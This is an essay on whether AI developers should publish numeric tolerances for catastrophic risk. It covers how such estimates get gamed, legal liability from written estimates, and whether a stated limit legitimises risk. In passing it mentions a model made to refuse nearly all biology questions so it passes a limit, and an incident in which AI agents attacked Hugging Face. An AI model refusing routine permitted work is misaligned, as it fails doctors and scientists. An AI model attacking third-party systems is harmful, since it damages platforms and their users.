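The chat results improved while the other two became worse. This would fit Goodhart's law if xAI had concentrated on chat refusals, but the cards don't show that it did. The versions differ, and xAI may have scored them differently. The chat test also used a general set of harmful requests, not the restricted queries in the 1-in-20 limit. Still, the results do show that a limit on chat answers alone wouldn't have caught the higher failure rates elsewhere.

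A developer could also meet a limit on answers by making its model refuse nearly every biology question. That would turn away doctors and scientists, who ask many of those questions. SpaceXSI, formerly SpaceXAI, considers refusing routine biological work as serious a risk as helping someone misuse biology.

xAI dropped both limits within a year of setting them. Its updated framework of December 2025 repeated them word for word (xAI, 2025), but the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 left them out (xAI, 2026). The new version refers to "risk tiers" without giving numbers, and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment" of the evidence. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* still has a section on a test called "MASK-Rectified", but the June framework sets no score that a model must reach.

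### Making estimates harder to bend

Having outsiders make the estimates would do little to fix this if the developer can hire five firms and publish only the report it likes best, because the lowest of five outside estimates is just as biased as the lowest of five internal ones. A regulator could assign the firms, or require the developer to register each study before it starts and publish every result. The developer would then have to compare its tolerance with the middle estimate, which in the example is 1 in 1,000 and exceeds the tolerance.

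The German study offers a little support for outside estimates. The banks' bias was smaller for borrowers with a credit rating from an independent agency. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have been reluctant to report a low figure when supervisors could compare it with the rating. Only 0.1% of the companies had such a rating, so this is weak evidence.

Another option is to have different people assess different steps of a scenario. If one analyst lowers the probability of each of six steps by a fifth, the total falls by about 74%, since 0.8^6 is 0.26. Separate assessors who know neither the total nor the tolerance can't tell how far they would have to lower their own step's probability to meet it. However, they might all underestimate if they work for the developer, and somebody still has to choose the steps. Adding an unnecessary step with a 50% chance of success halves the estimated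 risk, even if every assessor is honest.

Developers could also publish the range of estimates. In the example, the five estimates would typically run from about 1 in 15,000 to about 1 in 70, and a reader who saw both ends would be much less reassured than one who saw only the lowest. But if the highest estimate has to meet the tolerance, a developer will be tempted to choose teams that think alike, so the regulator would need some control over who takes part.

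Regulators could make their own estimates, or at least check the developer's from inside the company. The US policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on the oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear plants. Government agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards for each. Such oversight may not prevent low estimates. German banking supervisors had to approve every model before a bank could use it, and the estimates were still too low. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and the supervisors didn't have the resources to examine them all at once.

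A regulator with its own risk estimate could copy the Basel III approach and limit how far below it a developer's estimate may fall. Suppose the regulator puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 and lets developers report no less than a third of that. The lowest allowed figure would be 1 in 3,000, so the developer couldn't meet a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 by choosing a favourable risk model. It would have to persuade the regulator to lower its estimate. If the regulator is also under pressure, for example from a government that wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, the limit only moves the problem to the regulator's estimate.

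Punishing developers whose estimates later prove too low is the least promising remedy for understated risks of rare catastrophes. If a developer reports 1 in 15,000 per year and the true risk is 1 in 1,000, there is a 99% chance that ten years pass without a disaster to expose the error. If the disaster does happen, the developer can say it was unlucky, and no fine could undo the harm. Penalties make more sense for hiding evidence. A rule that made developers keep every draft estimate, and punished them for concealing the high ones, could deter deliberate understatement. It would not stop a company from disclosing all its drafts and arguing for the lowest.

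Regulators could penalize developers for getting smaller, checkable predictions wrong. A developer might have to forecast how often outside testers will get past its safeguards, or how many users it will ban for attempted cybercrime. If its forecasts were repeatedly too low, it would have to use more cautious assumptions in its catastrophe estimates, much as a bank has to hold more capital if its losses exceed its forecasts too often. Accurate forecasts of common events wouldn't prove that a developer's estimates of rare ones were right, but consistently optimistic forecasts would be a reason to distrust those estimates.

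### Would words be any harder to game?

Supporters of numeric tolerances can reply that developers bend verbal criteria too, and that outsiders are less likely to notice. Anthropic, for example, has said that it doesn't take the wording of one of its thresholds literally. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly linked most of its thresholds to particular tests, so either company could see the results before deciding which tests mattered.

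Less precise rules don't prevent gaming in banking either. Under the older Basel rules, every loan in a broad category required the same capital, so banks had an incentive to make the riskiest and most profitable loans in each category. Regulators let banks use their own risk models partly to stop this.

The xAI case also supports the reply. Critics could object to the coding-model exception because xAI had published a limit with no exceptions. Anyone can also compare the frameworks and see that the limits disappeared. If xAI had promised only "acceptable honesty", it could have relaxed its standard without changing the published wording.

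But those limits applied to test scores, which a developer can measure and report. It is much harder to see when a developer has picked a favorable estimate of a catastrophe's probability. A published risk of 1 in 15,000 looks the same whether it was the only estimate or the lowest of five. A verbal rating of "low" could hide the same choice, but readers are less likely to mistake it for a measurement.

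The same German banks' default estimates showed no comparable bias when the estimates didn't affect capital. If AI developers behave similarly, attaching a binding limit to a risk estimate could make the estimate less accurate and so less informative to the public. But developers would have some reason to look safe even without a limit, so their estimates might be biased anyway.

A regulator could look for this bias as Behn and colleagues did, by comparing estimates of the same risk from people with different stakes in the answer. It might ask each developer to assess a rival's model as well as its own, using the same method. Rivals would have a reason to exaggerate the risk, so their figures couldn't replace the developer's. But if a developer estimated its own risk at 1 in 15,000 and three rivals all put it near 1 in 500, the regulator would know which assumptions to examine first.

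## Does writing a number down create legal liability?

A developer that would never distort a risk estimate might still prefer not to write one down. Suppose its analysts put the yearly risk of a disaster at 1 in 2,000, the company releases the model anyway, and the disaster happens. In an American lawsuit, the victims' lawyers could obtain the estimate through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant documents from the other. They could then tell the jury that the company knew people might die and went ahead.

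This evidence matters most for punitive damages, which are added to compensation for victims' losses to punish especially bad conduct. In California, victims can seek punitive damages if the defendant acted with "conscious disregard" for other people's safety. A written probability of death is good evidence that the company was conscious of the risk.

### The Ford Pinto

Lawyers who warn against such documents often cite the Pinto, a small car that Ford sold in the 1970s. In the popular but partly wrong version of the story, Ford calculated that paying for deaths would be cheaper than spending $11 per car on a safer fuel tank.

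In May 1972, a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. According to the appeal judge Tamura (1981) in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, Ford knew from its own crash tests that the fuel tank leaked at 21 miles per hour, and the results had reached the managers who approved the car. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a collision roughly like this one.

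The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount. Gray's family received $559,680 but couldn't seek punitive damages, because California law didn't allow them in wrongful death suits.

The famous memo is a separate document. Two Ford engineers, Grush and Saunby, wrote it in 1973 for the federal road-safety regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. They compared the benefits and costs of meeting it:

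| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Fewer serious burns | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Fewer burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Changes to vehicles** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

"The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, corrects the popular story. The legal blog Overlawyered recommends the article as the best account (*Posts Tagged 'Ford'*). The memo covered rollovers, not rear-end collisions, in every manufacturer's cars and light trucks. Its figure of $200,000 per death came from the regulator, and it left out the cost of lawsuits. It can't have guided the Pinto's design, because the engineers wrote it after the car was on sale. The trial judge kept the memo out of evidence, so the Grimshaw jury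 never saw it.

But the jury did see other documents about costs, including a 1971 report in which Ford engineers recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add a protective layer to fuel tanks. Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers had knowingly left out cheap fixes to save money. The appeal court condemned Ford for balancing "human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

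So the true story still gives companies a reason to fear their own cost analyses. But the crash tests and Copp's testimony would have shown that Ford knew of the danger even if nobody had calculated the savings.

### How mock jurors treat a risk analysis

To test whether juries generally punish companies for analysing risk, the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a description of a car accident (*Corporate Risk Analysis*, 2000). He varied whether the company had carried out a risk analysis before deciding against a safety improvement. Where it had, the analysis showed the improvement would cost more than it was worth.

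Participants were more likely to award punitive damages if the company had done the analysis. The awards also tended to be larger, even when the analysis was sound and followed the methods that government regulators use.

A company that placed a higher value on a life fared worse still. This is perverse, because a higher value justifies more spending on safety. The changes in the Grush and Saunby memo would have been worth making if a death had counted for more than about $690,000 instead of $200,000. One likely explanation for the worse outcome is anchoring, in which people base their answer on a number they have just seen. Jurors who read that a company valued a life at millions of dollars may feel that the punishment has to be much larger to have any effect.

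Viscusi was writing soon after a Los Angeles jury had ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages for burns suffered by passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs had an internal 1973 memo in which an engineer, Edward Ivey, multiplied 500 fire deaths a year by $200,000 and divided by 41 million vehicles to get about $2.40 per vehicle. The judge reduced the award to about $1.1 billion. In 2003, the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a jury award like this, at about 45 times, would now be unlikely to survive.

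The psychologist Robert MacCoun replied to Viscusi in the same law review with *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*. He found the result unsurprising after the Pinto controversy, which he described as being about an $11 alteration to each car. Schwartz had corrected that version nine years earlier. If legal scholars still remember the case this way, a developer's lawyers can't expect jurors to remember it more accurately.

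Experiments of this kind are limited because people answering a survey don't hear weeks of evidence or argue with 11 other jurors. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert criticised related work by Viscusi and Reid Hastie as a poor basis for reforming the jury's role. Viscusi found in *Punitive Damages* that awards varied with how the company's analysis was presented at trial, so a skilled defence lawyer might reduce the award.

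### When an estimate helps the defence

Ordinary negligence law points the other way. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of taking a precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident without it and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. When a precaution reduces the probability but not to zero, *P* is the size of the reduction.

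Suppose a safeguard would cut the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The reduction is 0.08 percentage points, so the safeguard is worth $80 million a year. A developer that omits the safeguard is negligent if it costs $50 million a year but not if it costs $200 million. In the second case, a careful estimate is the developer's best evidence that it behaved reasonably. Viscusi argues in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that liability should lead companies to add safety until the next improvement costs as much as it is worth, and they can't find that point without estimating the risk.

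Avoiding an estimate also gives a company only limited protection. Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen, so a developer that never estimated the risk can still owe compensation. It has a better chance of avoiding punitive damages, although the victims could argue that refusing to estimate the risk was itself reckless.

Staying within a numeric tolerance would not necessarily protect a developer either. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year for an event that kills 1,000 people, and each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss at the limit is $1 million a year. If a $200,000 safeguard would remove the risk, a developer that left it out would be negligent under Hand's formula despite meeting its tolerance.

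The same analysis can help a company on negligence and hurt it on punitive damages, partly because the legal questions differ. For negligence, the jury asks whether the precaution was worth its cost, while for punitive damages it asks what the company knew and how much it cared. Jurors also judge after the accident, with an injured person in front of them and none of the people who used the product safely. And many people think it matters who gains and who loses. Hand's formula treats $10 million saved by a company and $10 million of harm to a stranger as equal, and jurors may reasonably refuse to.

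This gap could be especially wide for AI catastrophes. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that mock jurors made their largest errors about negligence when the probability was low and the loss was large. State judges were less likely to hold mistaken beliefs about risk or to demand zero risk.

### What an AI developer's files could reveal

California has already used a developer's own warnings and policies against it in a lawsuit. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over a July incident in which agents running on its experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that the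 company broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims, and the state is seeking civil penalties and an injunction, not punitive damages.

The state didn't need a probability to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger, so avoiding numbers protects a developer only partly. A figure would still make the argument simpler, since a company can dispute what it meant by "serious risk" more easily than what it meant by "1 in 2,000".

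Fear of lawsuits can also distort the words engineers use. In 2014, the US road-safety regulator released a General Motors training presentation from 2008 that listed 69 words employees should avoid in reports, including "deathtrap". The presentation suggested replacing "defect" with "does not perform to design". A developer that bans numbers for legal reasons may go on to ban frank descriptions.

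A developer may not be able to keep its risk estimates out of court. Attorney–client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents that a party prepares for litigation. Either rule is unlikely to cover an estimate that engineers make to decide whether to release a model, and sending a copy to a lawyer wouldn't change that. Some American courts have recognised a privilege for "self-critical analysis", but the federal appeals court that covers California refused in 1992 to extend it to routine safety reviews before an accident. A California state court rejected the privilege altogether in 1996.

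California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state could enforce a numeric limit in that framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may redact sensitive details from what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years. They also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives them a reason to be careful with both figures and reassuring words.

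One proposal would make probabilities much more important in court. In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should award punitive damages after smaller accidents to reflect catastrophes that could have happened and that no company could pay for. If an AI system caused $10 million of damage, and the same conduct had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, a court might add $100 million in punitive damages. If the developer persuaded the court that the chance was 1 in 100,000, it would pay only $10 million extra, so the proposal would give developers another reason to keep their estimates low.

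### What Anthropic told its investors

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026, it had to describe possible catastrophes in a legal document, its prospectus. "Risk factors" take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Associated Press' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in that section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

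Anthropic's prospectus gives no probability in its central warning about existential risk. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes the full sentence, which reports "concerns" among people inside and outside the company that sufficiently advanced AI could threaten humanity if developers don't use appropriate safeguards. The sentence doesn't say whether Anthropic shares those concerns. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks it plays down the danger considerably.

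This wording makes legal sense. The securities lawyer Ervine explains in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's ‘Judgment Day’?* (2026) that risk factors tell investors what makes the shares risky and protect the company against lawsuits. A broad verbal warning does both. US rules don't require probabilities, and Anthropic would have taken on extra legal risk by adding one. Investors can sue over a misleading statement in a prospectus, and although federal law gives companies some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, that protection doesn't apply to an initial public offering.

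Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, finds the warning unsurprising because Anthropic has long been vocal about such risks. Nolan cites Dario Amodei's public estimate of 10–25% as an example. That figure covers AI in general, so the company could hardly have used it in the prospectus as an estimate of its own risk. But Amodei's willingness to state a figure suggests that fear of lawsuits doesn't keep everyone at Anthropic from using numbers.

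Liability is a weak threat for the largest disasters. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a million people died and a court valued each life at $10 million, damages would be $10 trillion, which no developer could pay. Ervine notes that nobody could sue after human extinction. A company has more reason to worry that plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a smaller harm would use its estimate of extinction risk as evidence that it was reckless.

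There is no good public evidence that fear of lawsuits is why developers don't publish numeric tolerances. They might instead believe that nobody can estimate the risk, worry about customers and politicians, or never have chosen a limit. Their lawyers' advice could help settle the question, but it is privileged.

### Protecting honest estimates

Legislators could reduce the deterrent with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a bill from 2025, would have protected AI developers from some lawsuits if they published technical documents about their models. If the law protected any developer whose risk estimate was below its tolerance, it would reward low estimates. It would be safer to protect developers only if they published all their estimates and methods, however bad the results looked.

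Lawmakers could instead make safety analysis privileged. Since 2005, American hospitals have been able to report errors confidentially to patient safety organisations. Victims' lawyers generally can't obtain those reports, though they can still obtain the medical records. A similar rule might make AI developers franker in their internal estimates, but it would also hide those estimates from the public, so supporters of numeric tolerances would lose much of what they want.

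Aviation has a rule that avoids this conflict. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its reports on the causes of accidents, but nobody may use them as evidence in a suit for damages. If a developer's risk estimates had the same status, the public could read and criticise them without giving victims' lawyers new evidence. Courts might apply the rule only to punitive damages, so that victims could still use the estimates to win compensation. Either version would need an exception for developers that concealed or falsified their results.

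A regulator could also set the limit, so that a developer would no longer have to defend its own choice of how many deaths to risk. In most American lawsuits, meeting a government standard is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it. Nuclear power is an exception, because a federal appeals court held in 1995, in litigation over the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, that the government's numeric limits on radiation defined the operators' duty of care. Instruments can measure radiation at the edge of a plant, but none can measure whether an AI release carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

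Liability law can also use estimated probabilities, as it does for rocket launches. A US launch company must insure against the largest loss to the public that has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening, up to $500 million. The FAA, not the company, determines what that loss is. The requirement ensures that money is available for victims, and a company doesn't admit fault by buying the insurance. The same arrangement could be applied to frontier AI, starting with cyberattacks, because a regulator has at least some records of past losses to use in calculating the amount.

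## Does stating an acceptable risk of extinction make that risk seem legitimate?

A developer's lawyers may worry that a published number will be read as an admission of wrongdoing, but some critics of technology worry that it will be read as permission. If a government announced that a developer may run up to a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing human extinction, it would be allowing an expected 800,000 deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. No government would license a company to kill 800,000 people, yet a developer that estimated its risk at 1 in 20,000 could say it was following the rules.

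The objection combines three claims:

1. A numeric limit turns a wrong into a permitted quantity.
2. It moves the debate from whether to build a technology to how much risk to allow.
3. Once a developer meets the limit, it has less reason to reduce the risk further.

Critics of pollution and nuclear power have developed this objection much further than writers on AI have. Koessler and colleagues discuss four main arguments against numeric tolerances for AI, and this objection isn't one of them.

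### A limit as permission

In *Risk Society* (1992), the sociologist Ulrich Beck attacked official limits on toxic substances in air, water and food. "Whoever limits pollution has also concurred in it", he wrote. He argued that such limits turn a rule against poisoning people into a rule about how much people may poison each other. A factory that stays within the limits has officially poisoned nobody, so the fears of people who fall ill can be dismissed. Beck also imagined a gang of poisoners who ask a judge to acquit them because each gave the victim less than the permitted dose. Ten AI developers could similarly defend their combined risk by pointing out that each stayed within its own limit.

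Beck concedes that limits may prevent the worst pollution. He compares them with a world in which nobody poisons anybody, but the current alternative for frontier AI is to have no limit on the probability of catastrophe. A developer can already run a 1% risk of extinction without breaking any numeric rule. Beck's argument doesn't settle the behavioural question of whether a limit would make people more comfortable with that risk than having no limit does.

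The best-known evidence that a rule can work as permission comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten centres for 20 weeks. Parents had to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for being ten or more minutes late. These centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

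| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high for the four weeks after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data can't rule out either. Parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and they may have inferred from the fine that nothing worse than a small charge would follow. Or the fine may have changed how they saw lateness, so that they felt they were buying a service rather than abusing a teacher's kindness.

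Fines don't always have this effect. In January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining parents for late pick-ups, which then fell from about 159 a month to 96. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, credit the way the town introduced the fine. It consulted parents first and explained the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. The fine covered all 32 of the town's centres, so there was no comparison group, but the result suggests that people are less likely to treat a penalty as a price if its moral purpose is clear and a harsher penalty can follow.

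A tolerance differs from a fine because a developer pays nothing for a risk below the limit, so the Haifa result is more relevant to penalties for exceeding the limit. A large developer could easily treat SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation as the price of a release. The closest thing to a tolerance in Haifa was the ten-minute grace period. If parents who used to arrive one minute late had started to arrive nine minutes late, that would suggest people use up whatever a limit allows. The published figures count late pick-ups but don't record how late parents were, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

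### Whether to build, or how much risk to allow

The claim about shifting the debate goes back to *The Whale and the Reactor*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner, which contrasts the words "hazard" and "risk". If a deep pit beside a path that children take to school is called a hazard, people agree that somebody should fill it or fence it off. Once they call it a risk, they start to ask how likely a child is to fall in, how much a fence would cost and whether the road is more dangerous, and they put off acting until there is better research.

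Winner thinks critics also concede too much when they use the word "risk." People take risks in the hope of gain, so critics who agree to discuss a factory's "risks" tacitly accept that it brings benefits and that they receive some of them. He compares environmentalists who enter such a debate to a novice at a poker table where the cards are stacked against him. He advises them to talk about pollution or injustice instead.

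Winner makes an exception for cases where the harm is truly uncertain, such as accidents in early research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. An AI catastrophe seems to be one of these cases, because extinction hasn't happened and nobody can point to its victims. But Winner adds that the chance of a lethal microbe escaping is a different question from whether humans should take control of their own evolution. Similarly, a limit on the probability of extinction doesn't address whether a few companies should build machines more capable than people, even if they could do it safely.

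Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, share Winner's suspicion of industry but differ on thresholds, which they think democratic institutions should set in line with those for other safety-critical systems. They argue that because no public body has agreed on acceptable risks from AI, developers and AI safety organisations have decided for themselves which risks are acceptable. In their view, these groups use a supposed arms race with China and speculative extinction risks to justify lower safety standards for military AI.

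The two works even disagree about the engineer Chauncey Starr, an advocate of nuclear power. Winner names him as someone who gains from talk of risk. Khlaaf and West treat him as a model because he thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave others to decide which to accept. But Starr himself recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths per million people per year, which he based on the risks of ordinary life.

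It therefore matters who sets the limit. A developer that announces an acceptable chance of extinction has already decided to build. A legislature could first debate whether anyone should build, and might decide that no level of risk is low enough. It might also skip that debate because a number is easier to negotiate.

### After the limit is met

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for the process of getting used to departures from a standard because nothing has gone wrong so far. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces this process through the Space Shuttle's O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. The design did not allow for any erosion of the seals. After the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They calculated that a seal could lose even more material and still hold,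 so they accepted the damage. When later flights came back with worse erosion, they accepted that too, until a joint failed and destroyed *Challenger*. Vaughan concluded that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that each decision had seemed reasonable in light of the one before.

A calculated safety margin evidently helped people treat a warning sign as normal. But the danger grew because people kept loosening the standard, even though it originally allowed no erosion at all. A fixed, published limit might have made each change harder to overlook. Critics see similar drift in AI even without a limit on probability. *If Anyone Builds It* accuses Anthropic of altering its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it finds it can't meet them.

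*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who accepts a risk of extinction once can be persuaded to accept it again. It compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving every round is (5/6)^100, or about 1 in 83 million. The post concludes that people must refuse such risks from now on, unless AI would lower the total risk of extinction or the alternative would be worse.

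Repeated risks lead to near-certain disaster only if they don't shrink fast enough. If the first risk is 1% and each later one is half the size of the last, the total never exceeds 2%. One commenter replied that success with AI might bring lasting safety, so there would be no further rounds of risk. Still, the argument about repeated risks is a good reason to limit the total instead of granting a new allowance with every release. If the limit for the century were 1%, a release with a 0.4% risk would leave about 0.6% for everything after it.

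Companies sometimes keep improving after they meet a limit. The economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in 2008 that American pulp and paper mills often discharged far less pollution than their permits allowed. One reason is that discharges fluctuate, so a mill that aims exactly for its limit will sometimes exceed it and risk a fine. An AI developer has less reason to leave such a margin, because nobody can measure its risk of causing extinction and catch it slightly above the limit.

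### When a number makes a risk look worse

Putting a number on a wrong can also provoke outrage. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) told participants about a hospital administrator who could pay for a transplant to save a boy's life or spend the $1 million on other hospital needs. Participants thought less of an administrator who saved the boy after long thought than of one who did so at once. When the choice was between the lives of two boys, they preferred the administrator who thought for longer. Tetlock calls a choice between a life and money a "taboo trade-off" because people condemn anyone who even seems to consider it.

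A developer that published an acceptable chance of extinction would show that it had considered accepting one. The public might react much less angrily if the developer presented the choice as weighing lives against other lives, for example by citing the diseases AI could cure. Regulators have published limits on the risk of death for decades, so the taboo doesn't prevent governments from setting them. Tetlock's participants judged one person's decision in a story, so their answers can't show whether a limit would lead companies to run more risk or less.

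The reaction to AI researchers' own risk estimates in September 2026 is a closer comparison. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger was backing that post when he gave his figure of more than 10% for the next decade. Axios reported that people outside the laboratories increasingly heard such figures as a safety alarm. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. Axios said almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

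If Anyone Builds It, which is based on a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a similar comparison. Dario Amodei had told Congress that AI models, like cars and aeroplanes, are useful machines that can be lethal if badly designed or misused. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this "seems disingenuous" from someone who sees a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe for civilisation. Amodei's analogy sounds ordinary until a reader knows that figure and can see that no airline could operate at anything like that level of risk.

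These numbers did not limit the debate to how much risk to allow. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. But the figures were large personal forecasts, not proposed limits. An official limit of 1 in 10,000 per year adds up to about 0.1% over a decade, a hundredth of Hubinger's figure, and might well sound reassuring. It might sound less so if expressed as 800,000 expected deaths a year.

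### "Intolerable above" and "acceptable below"

Careful wording can answer part of the objection. Calling a risk above 1 in 10,000 "intolerable" does not imply that a smaller risk is acceptable. The companies that made the Seoul commitments promised to say which risks would be "intolerable", whereas the EU's Code of Practice refers to "acceptable systemic risk". The New York Review of Books pointed out that even the book *Acceptable Risk* refers only to "acceptable-risk problems".

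A limit can also come with a duty to keep reducing the risk. UK nuclear regulation has a middle band between "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable" risk, where an operator is already below the upper limit but must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Koessler and colleagues explain that the operator can usually stop only when the cost of a further safeguard would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

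For extinction, the duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) could be far more demanding than the limit itself. If each life is valued at $10 million, reducing the annual chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $80 billion a year. A developer would have to adopt any safeguard that achieved this for less, and some that cost more. In practice, nobody could show that a safeguard had reduced the risk by one in a million, so developers and regulators would argue about whether it had. Koessler and colleagues also report complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation.

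This duty directly addresses the worry that developers will stop reducing risk once they meet the limit. It does much less to answer the other two claims. Many people will still hear "intolerable above 1 in 10,000" as "fine below it", and a duty to reduce the risks of a technology presupposes that somebody is allowed to build it.

### Testing the objection

The claim that a number can turn a wrong into something permitted has the best behavioural evidence, but that evidence concerns small fines for lateness, and the result in the French town was the opposite. Vaughan's history makes it plausible that people relax as they get used to a risk, though it doesn't show that a numeric limit causes this. The claim that numbers displace the question of whether to build rests mainly on Winner's argument, and the events of September 2026 are some evidence against it.

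Researchers could test all three claims with a randomised experiment. Every participant would read the same description of an AI developer, including its benefits and its estimated 1 in 20,000 chance per year of causing extinction. One group would read nothing about a limit. A second would read that the government considers risks below 1 in 10,000 acceptable. A third would read that the government considers risks above 1 in 10,000 intolerable and requires developers to keep reducing smaller ones. Participants would then say whether the company should be allowed to continue, write down what they would ask it, and divide a budget between new products and further safeguards.

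If stating an acceptable risk makes that risk seem legitimate, survey respondents who read that a company's risk was "acceptable" should be more willing to let the company continue than respondents who saw no limit. They should also ask less often whether it should build the technology at all, and choose to spend less on safeguards. The survey should include engineers and officials, who would work with the limit, as well as members of the public. A survey can't reproduce the pressures inside a company, so a regulator that introduced limits could apply them to some types of risk first and check whether developers' safety spending fell where a limit was in force.

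## May a risk of death be imposed on people who have not agreed to it?

Suppose a man points a gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger for fun, knowing that the gun has a 1 in a million chance of firing. It doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. Most people would say the man has wronged the stranger, even though traffic exposes the average American to about the same risk of death every three days. The size of the risk can't explain the difference. The stranger hasn't agreed to the man's game and gains nothing from it, whereas most Americans depend on the traffic that endangers them.

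Some philosophers think we must ask who may impose a risk, and on whom, before setting a numeric tolerance for it. This objection would apply even if publishing a limit never made anyone more comfortable with the danger. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) cites Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks" (1985) for the point that risks don't simply exist, because people take them, run them or impose them on others. On this view, it matters morally whether someone hoping to earn a fortune risks their own life or somebody else's.

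Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a factory. Only one repairman can stop it, and he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after finishing the job. The manager could instead let the gas out, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is let out. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights. If he volunteered, most of that objection would disappear, even though the probabilities would be the same.

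### If every imposed risk violates a right

Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small the chance of killing people must be before imposing it does not violate their rights, if killing them does. The strictest answer is that no chance is small enough. John Oberdiek has argued that imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if no harm follows, because it takes away some of their safe options. A trap hidden in a field, for instance, limits where a walker can safely go, even if the walker never steps on it.

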